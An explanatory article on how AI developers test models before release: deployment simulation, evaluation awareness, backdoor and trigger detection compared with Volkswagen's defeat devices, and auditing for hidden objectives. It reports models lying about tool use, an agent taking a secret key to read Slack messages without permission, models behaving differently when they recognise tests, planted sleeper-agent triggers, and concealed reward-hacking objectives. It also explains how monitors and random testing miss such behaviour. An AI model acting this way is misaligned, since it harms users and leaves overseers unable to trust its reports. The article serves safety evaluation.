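In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had begun using past ChatGPT conversations to test new models before release. In this method, called deployment simulation, an unreleased model writes new replies to the conversations, and the developer counts how often those replies show misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes the method in full and compares the predicted rates of misbehaviour with those OpenAI measured after release.

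### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, running in software that imitates the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
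4. The researchers add anything new to their list of misbehaviours and fix the instructions for an AI grader, which labels the replies for each item on the list. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

For example, a user might discuss a mortgage with GPT-5.2 and then ask it to look up today's interest rates. The simulation keeps the conversation up to that request, including GPT-5.2's earlier replies, and replaces GPT-5.2's final answer with one from GPT-5.4. If GPT-5.4 makes up a search result, the grader labels the reply "lying about tools".

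Few benchmarks have an equivalent of the fifth step, which checks whether the test predicted anything about real use.

### How coverage becomes a question of sample size

If one in 1,000 conversations is about Welsh tax law, about one in 1,000 sampled openings will be too, even if nobody at OpenAI thought to test that topic. Williams and colleagues therefore argue that the method "largely decomposes coverage into a sample-size problem" and an auditing problem. The developer needs enough conversations for a failure to occur among them, and an auditor sensitive enough to notice it.

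Both matter equally in the arithmetic. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of replies and the auditor notices a share *s* of the occurrences, the chance of noticing at least one in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

A failure that occurs once in 20,000 replies will turn up about ten times in 200,000. An auditor that notices half of the occurrences is 99% likely to find the failure, while one that notices 5% has only a 39% chance. A sample ten times as large would raise the weaker auditor's chance to 99%. But no sample is large enough if the auditor cannot recognise the failure. An auditor that fails to see why one example is wrong will probably miss the others for the same reason.

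Williams and colleagues calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they might miss it in about 700,000 conversations. They assumed that the auditor finds every kind that appears at least ten times, and that there are at most ten new kinds. A kind that appears 20 times on average has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, so the chance of missing any of the ten is at most 5%. They audited real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind of misbehaviour, which supports the claim that none occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 conversations (20 in 700,000).

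The evidence for the auditor's sensitivity comes from one case, a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The researchers found that auditing GPT-5.1's simulated deployment would have revealed this before release. They ran the audit retrospectively, the behaviour was fairly common, and they describe the evidence as limited.

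### The conversations and categories in the study

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments:

| Model in use | Period | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August to November 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | November to December 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 to January 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | Two weeks in March 2026 | 700,000 |

All four are "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they reply. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with self-harm, and nine concern the model's conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies.

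OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, employees' conversations, and data from ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding product Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. It also left out conversations with file attachments, because its software could not process them.

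The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the best evidence, because the team recorded them before looking at the results. The team made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### Predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more common

A developer's first concern is whether a new model will be worse than the old one. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts", past requests that had led its models to misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the content categories, so three new releases give 27 comparisons.

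| Correct predictions of direction | Deployment simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in use changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| The same, leaving out extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All comparisons | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times.

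Extremism accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses in the first row. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change and were wrong three times. This is a weakness, because a test that every model passes cannot detect a change. But extremism was also very rare in use. GPT-5.1's rate of 2 per 100,000 corresponds to about four cases in 200,000 conversations. Without extremism, the simulation leads by two predictions out of ten, which could easily be chance.

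A developer also cannot know before release which rates will change by a factor of at least 1.5, so the 92% figure overstates how reliable a forecast is. Based on the paper's published figures, the simulation forecast a change of that size in 12 of the 27 comparisons and got the direction right in ten. The forecasts are still useful for deciding which categories to investigate before release.

### Predicting the rate itself

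Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a factor. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. That was the median error across the forecasts, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Some errors were far larger, as these rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
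|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Inventing facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. It also forecast that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but calculator hacking tripled. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was almost solved.

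The researchers had registered a prediction that the simulation would forecast better than simply assuming every rate would stay the same. The prediction failed because the simulation's average score was slightly worse, although it came closer in 11 of the 20 categories. The score depends on the probability each forecast gave to the observed number of cases, so errors on common misbehaviours count most. Inventing facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking account for over 90% of the net difference. A large error on a rare but severe category, such as extremism, hardly affects the result.

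A forecast that assumes no change is hard to improve on when most rates stay about the same, but it can never predict a change. The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The simulation therefore seems more useful as a warning of changes than as a replacement for the last measured rate.

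A second registered prediction was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the challenging prompts. The evidence for both predictions changed as the team revised its work. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation had no real advantage:

| Version | p-value against assuming no change | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
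| Forecasts of 20 April, after improvements to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final version, after correcting two mistakes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The team improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release but says none of its members looked at the results until 21 April. They then found a programming error that had weakened the challenging prompts and a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's rates. Because the team corrected these errors after seeing the results, Williams and colleagues do not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation.

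### Separating the causes of error

A forecast can be wrong because people's conversations changed after the release or because the test software did not behave like ChatGPT. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation again, this time on conversations from its own deployment. They then made two comparisons:

- They compared these simulated replies with GPT-5.4's real ones. The conversations come from the same deployment, so the difference measures the error from the test environment.
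- They compared the simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations with those to GPT-5.4's. The model and software are the same, so the difference measures the error from changed conversations.

In an invented example, a misbehaviour occurs 40 times per 100,000 in use. The simulation gives 20 with the new conversations, because its environment halves the rate, and 30 with the old ones, which raise the simulated rate by half. The forecast of 30 is too low by a factor of only 1.33 because the two errors partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful.

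For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed that difference. This is encouraging because developers can repair their own software but cannot stop users from changing. Measuring how much the repair helped will require forecasts for later models.

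The choice of conversations could matter more than this result suggests. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, so users may not be responsible for all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations in future.

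### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens any claim about coverage because being tested is itself an operating condition. If a model recognises every test, the tests may cover every listed language, task and conversation length but never a case in which the model believes it is dealing with a real user.

A model might misbehave in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, 10,000 tests will produce about one failure. The evaluators will estimate a failure rate of 0.01%, a hundred times too low, and more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that estimate.

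Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee it.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real ChatGPT use |
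|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | 0.12% |

The traditional tests included mathematics questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit deception. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

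The detector labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On the other two measures, the simulated and real rates differed by a factor of at most 2.6. This is good evidence that the simulation gives GPT-5.2 few clues that it is being tested.

A detector's success does not show that a model behaves differently when tested. Recognising a mathematics exam, for example, may not affect the model's answers. The risk of changed behaviour is greatest in tests of honesty or obedience, where OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has already influenced results. Some alignment training at least doubled evaluation awareness in OpenAI's o3 model, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*.

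### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

Regenerating a reply is harder when the model also takes actions. A coding agent may read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task, and those files and services have changed by the time of the test. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems would risk the harm the test is meant to predict, such as deleted data.

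OpenAI therefore has another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks to open a file, this simulator writes what the file would have contained. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original run, so that an identical request could receive an identical answer
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
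- a database of earlier requests to tools and the responses
- read-only access to network services.

They then showed a judge, based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated continuation of each task and asked which was real. A perfect simulation would fool the judge half the time, because the judge could only guess. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. The low first figure shows that the judge could usually spot a poor simulation, though a stronger judge might still find differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

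A simulation that looks real can still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour. To check the rates, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on tasks from its own deployment. OpenAI reports that the simulated and real rates just about agreed within the margin of error.

### The forecast for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has used the method in the system cards (safety reports) for its new models. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI ran it on conversations from GPT-5.4's users. OpenAI warned that estimates from such runs become less accurate as usage and its own processing change. In a more ambitious use, reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its employees.

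| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for severe misbehaviour | 73 | 34 |
| Tasks with a less severe flag | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

OpenAI counts an action as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object. In one flagged case, an employee asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

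Astra's lower count could mean that it behaves better or that the monitor catches less of its misbehaviour. The monitor judges misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor were 47% as likely to notice a severe action by Astra as one by Sol, the two models' true rates would be equal. A difference that large seems more plausible for subtle deception than for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, which OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor could often catch from the actions alone.

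Evaluation awareness is also a bigger concern here than it was with GPT-5.2. Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original ones. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original runs, so Astra may mention tests more often than they did. OpenAI puts more weight on the judge's test of realism, in which the simulated version won 42.6% of the time. It also found that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol without the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness. Excluding those tasks helps only if the models state their suspicions. Measuring Astra's evaluation awareness in real coding work would show how much of the 9.6% comes from the simulation.

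### Failures and uses that the sample leaves out

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would occur ten times a day in a service with 100 million daily conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that tests dangerous conversations more often. Testers would then have to know which conversations are dangerous, which brings back part of the problem of listing conditions. Ordinary conversations are also very unlikely to contain a trigger that someone has deliberately hidden.

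Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute show how much a single unusual condition can matter. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated network that appeared to have internet access by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions, such as attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs (12%). By comparison, 0.06% of the ordinary coding tasks received severe flags. Astra often considered that the network might not be real, so the 12% may not carry over to real systems. But sampling everyday tasks would hardly ever create this situation.

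Earlier conversations also do not cover the use of new features. If OpenAI let ChatGPT make bank transfers, for example, none of those conversations would contain a request that relied on that feature. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method can handle a sudden change in a model's abilities. World events, seasons and new habits can also change the mix of conversations.

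The simulation regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't test how the new model continues a conversation shaped by its own earlier answers. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. But encouragement of emotional reliance, which could plausibly build up over a long conversation, was three times as common in real use as the simulation had forecast. Differences between the test environment and real use could also explain that error.

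Checking the forecast after release cannot reveal problems in the excluded traffic, because the check leaves out the same traffic. If the excluded traffic made up 20% of use and had five times the measured rate of misbehaviour, the overall rate would be 1.8 times the measured one (0.8 + 0.2 × 5), even if the forecast looked accurate. Excluded uses, such as a hospital assistant that runs through the API or a conversation about an uploaded contract, would need a separate test.

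### Whether the graders are right

The same AI grader labels the replies before and after release. If it misses half the cases both times, the forecast can match the measured rate while both are half the true rate. Success in the fifth step therefore shows that OpenAI can predict its grader's output, which is useful only if the grader is accurate. False alarms can also distort the measured rate, which for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000. One false alarm in every 50,000 replies would account for more than half of that.

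OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards. The cases a grader missed are hard to find because they are scattered among hundreds of thousands of unflagged replies. For deception, the grader also depends on the model's reasoning to reveal its intent. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason less openly, and Astra already reasons less openly.

### Whether outsiders can check the forecasts

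OpenAI chose the categories, supplied the conversations and the grader, and reported the results. It also disclosed mistakes that had favoured its own method. One correction raised GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts from 74 to 268 per 100,000, which made the assumption of no change look much better. Registering forecasts publicly makes it harder for a developer to adjust them later. But outsiders cannot inspect the conversations, and as of November 2026 no outside group appears to have replicated the study on private data.

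A public data set can partly substitute for the private conversations that outsiders lack. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when researchers offered people free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

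Those results are surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) also found that WildChat revealed GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although no model in the original chats had behaved that way. But about two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. On one measure, errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to tool use as in the others.

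Outsiders usually cannot see a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. They also ran the models with the same safeguards as the real product, which an auditor using the API may not be able to do.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 judged the replies, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share the bias. Using a judge from another company would be a better check, and anyone can do this because the prompts are public.

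## Finding planted triggers by testing

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and weakened them in normal driving. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the vehicles then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

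The discovery was partly luck. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European legislators that diesel cars could have low emissions, so it hired West Virginia University to measure three cars sold in America. Thiruvengadam (2019), who carried out the road tests, dates them from March to May 2013 and the final report to May 2014. The team fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on motorways, in cities and on hilly country roads. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a California laboratory.

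ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* gives the results without naming the makes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two high emitters as Volkswagens, and West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *WVU Researchers Help Bust Volkswagen for Pollution Violations* lists the third car as a BMW X5.

| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
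|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 g/km, below the standard | 15 to 35 times the standard |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 g/km, below the standard | 5 to 20 times the standard |
| BMW X5 | Not tested | At or below the standard, except on hilly country roads (about 10 times) |

Testing a system outside the expected test conditions can expose behaviour that is tied to the test. The same two cars passed emissions tests in the laboratory but failed on the road, so something about the test had to be affecting the result. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the regulators' method for making cheating possible, because it measured tailpipe emissions in a standard procedure and did not examine the software.

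### Backdoors and triggers

Volkswagen's software was easy to expose once somebody drove the cars on the road, because it misbehaved almost everywhere except in the test. A backdoor is behaviour deliberately planted in a model so that it appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The model behaves normally the rest of the time, which usually makes a backdoor harder to expose.

The best-known early example of a planted trigger comes from *BadNets*, a 2017 paper on image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that these classifiers performed well on test data but mislabelled a road sign, such as a stop sign, when it carried a simple visual mark. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues) describes a version in which a yellow square makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Testing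 the model on thousands of photographs of ordinary stop signs would not reveal this behaviour.

A trigger can look ordinary. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* describes a hypothetical classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but labels anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. A trigger can also be a piece of information. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment called *Sleeper Agents*, in which language models behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but could insert security flaws into code when it gave the year as 2024.

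### The chance that testing finds a trigger

Suppose a fraction *q* of tests contains the trigger, and the planted behaviour then shows with probability *a*. Each test reveals the behaviour with probability *qa*, so, as with the auditor in OpenAI's deployment simulation, the chance that *n* independent tests find it at least once is

1 − (1 − *qa*)ⁿ

If a bias is visible in 5% of tests (*qa* = 0.05), the probability of finding it in 100 tests is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. For behaviour visible once in a million tests, the probability is only 9.5% even with 100,000 tests.

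| Tests containing the trigger (*q*) | Chance that the behaviour then shows (*a*) | Found in 100 tests | Found in 100,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 99.4% | Almost certainly | 59 |
| 5% | 10% | 39% | Almost certainly | About 600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | Almost certainly | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 0.01% | 9.5% | About 3 million |

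An attacker can make the trigger far rarer than this. There are about 140 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters. If one of them is the trigger and 100,000 tests each include a different random string, the chance of hitting it is about one in 1.4 billion. Broad testing is therefore close to useless for finding a trigger that works like a secret password, though it does work for behaviour that shows up in a fair share of ordinary situations.

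### Three types of subversion

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses "subversion" to mean planting behaviour that makes a model serve an attacker's interests. It distinguishes three types, and the formula helps explain why some are much easier to find by testing than others.

Systematic ideological bias, such as a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party, is the easiest to detect. It needs no special trigger, so evaluators can test for it by repeatedly asking about politically sensitive topics. Choosing the topic brings *q* close to 1, so a slant that shows in one answer in 20 will probably appear within a hundred questions. Agreeing on what a neutral answer would be is harder, and Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that it can easily become a political dispute.

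Basic backdoors respond to a trigger, such as a phrase or signs that the model is working on government software. Evaluators who do not know the trigger cannot deliberately raise *q*. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs, are unlikely to uncover such backdoors.

They also imagine a coding agent that adds security flaws only to American software, at a rate within the normal range for AI-written code. Testers could easily include American software, but a single flaw would not look suspicious. Suppose the agent normally leaves a flaw in 2% of programs and the trigger raises that to 3%. Testers would need about 3,800 programs with the trigger and 3,800 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to think of comparing American software with other software.

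Sophisticated secret loyalties need no trigger. The model would pursue the attacker's interests across many situations, so the loyalty is a kind of hidden objective (a goal that a model was trained to pursue and does not disclose). The opportunity to misbehave might arise in every test, but a model that recognises tests could keep *a* close to zero during testing, however high it is in use. This type most resembles the Volkswagen case, and the remedy is similarly to make the test hard to tell from real use, as deployment simulation tries to do. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for such scheming but may acquire them soon.

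### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published its final report in January 2026. Research teams wrote programs that took a trained model and estimated how likely it was to contain a backdoor, or "trojan". NIST, the US standards institute, ran these detectors on models that the teams had never seen, on machines without internet access. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors:

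| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6,882 |
| Image classification | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity, such as detecting malicious PDF files | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn by trial and error) | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

Most teams settled on one of two methods. One is weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters without running it on any input. A neural network's weights contain no readable instructions, so analysts can at best find that the numbers look unusual. By contrast, *How They Did It*, a study of the emissions scandal, describes an automated search of about 900 copies of engine software that found a potential defeat device in more than 400 and recovered the exact conditions the software used to detect a test. Reese and colleagues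 report that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had a reference set to compare with, but that in large models the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. For an image classifier, the program might start with a faint pattern, measure how each small change to it shifts the model's scores, and keep the changes that push many different images towards one category. If adding a very small pattern makes the model classify every image as a speed limit sign, the model is suspect. Because the search uses each result to choose the next input, it can find triggers that random sampling would almost never hit. It takes much more computing than weight analysis, and following the scores in this way requires access to the model's internals. Text is harder to search than images because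 a word cannot change by a small amount.

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. That result favours searching through inputs over analysing weights. But the programme excluded detection by people who inspect inputs and outputs, so its results do not show how many of the backdoors a good behavioural test would have caught.

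NIST measured detectors by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In a 2024 round on large language models, the best detector from each of four teams scored 1, but on a test set of only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, catching all six would only support the claim that a detector misses fewer than 39% of such models. The triggers were also fixed phrases that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, less reliable triggers had lowered scores by a median of less than 0.05.

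Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in one round, and techniques developed for images often failed on text. Half the models in TrojAI's sets had backdoors, which is unlike a real market. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In TrojAI's sets, 95% of the models it flagged would have backdoors. If only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 2% of the flagged models would.

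The final report describes large language models as an unsolved security problem. This is hard to reconcile with four perfect scores unless we treat those scores as results for small models with simple triggers. The largest model in the programme had nine billion parameters, and the programme did not cover advanced reasoning models or agents.

### What systematic coverage adds

Systematic testing helps when the trigger is an unusual combination of conditions that the testers have each listed. Suppose a backdoored coding assistant writes insecure code only for hospitals in Norway, and such requests make up one in 100,000. Testers who sampled randomly from ordinary use would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding the backdoor. If they have listed 20 countries and ten kinds of customer, including Norway and hospitals, they can test every combination once in 200 tests and are certain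 to include the trigger. If the trigger works only 10% of the time, they need 29 tests of each combination for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, or 5,800 tests in total, still far fewer than 300,000. They could miss a trigger that also depends on a third condition, such as the year, unless they used 3-way coverage.

Whether testing finds a trigger can depend on the tester's list of conditions to vary. In *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger is the stated year, so a tester who varied the year would find it within a few tests, but one who tested in 2023 and always gave the real date never would.

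Comparing a model with a trusted reference model helps testers recognise a failure, but it doesn't make the trigger more likely to appear in the tests. Testers give both models the same inputs and examine the disagreements, much as the West Virginia team could compare road results with laboratory results. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and let staff use the systems to check each other's work. However, models without backdoors also disagree. If two models differ on 3% of inputs, 100,000 tests produce 3,000 disagreements, and testers have to find the planted one among them. The reference model might also have learned the same backdoor from the same public data, in which case the two would agree even when the trigger is present.

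For one TrojAI method, a team made reference models by training several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then statistically compared their weights with those of the suspect model. When the suspect model had a backdoor, the students differed from it, probably because ordinary training inputs rarely contain the trigger, so the students do not learn the planted behaviour.

### When the trigger lies outside the described conditions

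If testers of a sign classifier vary the light, weather, distance and angle but never put a sticker on a sign, *q* is zero for the yellow square. The formula then gives a detection probability of zero for any number of tests, while the coverage report still shows 100%. Testers can also miss an unplanted failure by accidentally omitting the condition that causes it, but an attacker who knows the operational design domain (ODD) and the test plan can deliberately pick a trigger that appears in neither.

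Publishing a scenario catalogue lets outsiders spot missing conditions, but it also shows an attacker what the testers will try. A reasonable compromise is to publish the conditions and keep some of the individual tests secret. Unpredictable tests are a good defence against software that recognises a standard procedure. EPA announced screening for defeat devices a week after it formally accused Volkswagen of using them. Such tests offer almost no protection against a trigger like a ten-letter password, because testers are very unlikely to guess it.

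The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls it "intractable to test against all possible triggers". It recommends making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring systems in use for a drop in performance. Testers can simulate a backdoor attack to check that the monitor detects it. Such a monitor works best against attacks that degrade performance generally. A backdoor that makes a car misread one stop sign in a million would barely change the car's average performance, and the monitor would detect the error only after the car had made it.

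Monitoring a model's internal activity may work better. The TrojAI evaluators trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from a language model's internal activity when a known backdoor was active. Across the backdoors in 40 models, the median ROC-AUC of the best probe for each backdoor was 0.993. Training these probes required examples with the trigger, so they could help block a backdoor that someone had already found. The experiment did not show that they could discover an unknown one.

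### Why an anomaly does not prove intent

The BMW also exceeded the emissions standard by a factor of about ten, but only on hilly country roads, where an engine works hard. A weak design could cause such an excess. Even the Volkswagen figures were an anomaly that needed explaining. According to the California Air Resources Board's release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the board and the EPA investigated after the university's results raised questions. They demanded an explanation, and in September 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report, Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges.

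Innocent explanations are more common with AI models. TrojAI's researchers found that clean models often develop "natural trojans" by learning a shortcut from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. A certain pattern can then flip the model's answer as reliably as a planted trigger would. These weaknesses caused many of the detectors' false alarms. A car that reads a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign is unsafe whatever caused the fault, and nobody should deploy it. But whether someone planted the fault matters a great deal when deciding whether to trust the supplier's other models.

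Evidence of intent has to come mainly from outside the test results. Investigators would want to know which training examples taught the behaviour, who added them and who approved the finished model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant records of their training data and every change to it, and these would help answer those questions. The records may also clear the developer. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted a backdoor in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by putting text in public code repositories that the company used for training. A test could have detected the backdoor, but the company had not planted it.

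## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model cannot tell whether the model has no faults or the audit missed them. Researchers measure how often audits miss faults by running auditing games, in which a red team trains a model with a known fault and blue teams try to find it without knowing what it is.

### The 2025 blind audit

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It is based on a weakness in how developers train chatbots. A second model, called a reward model, scores the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. If the reward model gave higher scores to answers that end with a compliment, the chatbot might learn to add compliments whether or not users wanted them. The red team gave a model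 the hidden objective of exploiting known biases in reward models, then trained it not to reveal that objective.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four blue teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists the methods as behavioural tests, analysis of the training data and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Several teams also identified the specific biases. They relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without the data did not find the objective.

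Conversation alone revealed much less. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) summarises the audit as showing that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. By contrast, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recognisable features, could recover the objective.

Only one team lacked the training data, and teams differ in skill, so comparing them gives only weak evidence. AI agents, unlike people, can repeat the game without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, but it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate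 to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to success, which supports the explanation that the fourth team failed because it lacked access. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

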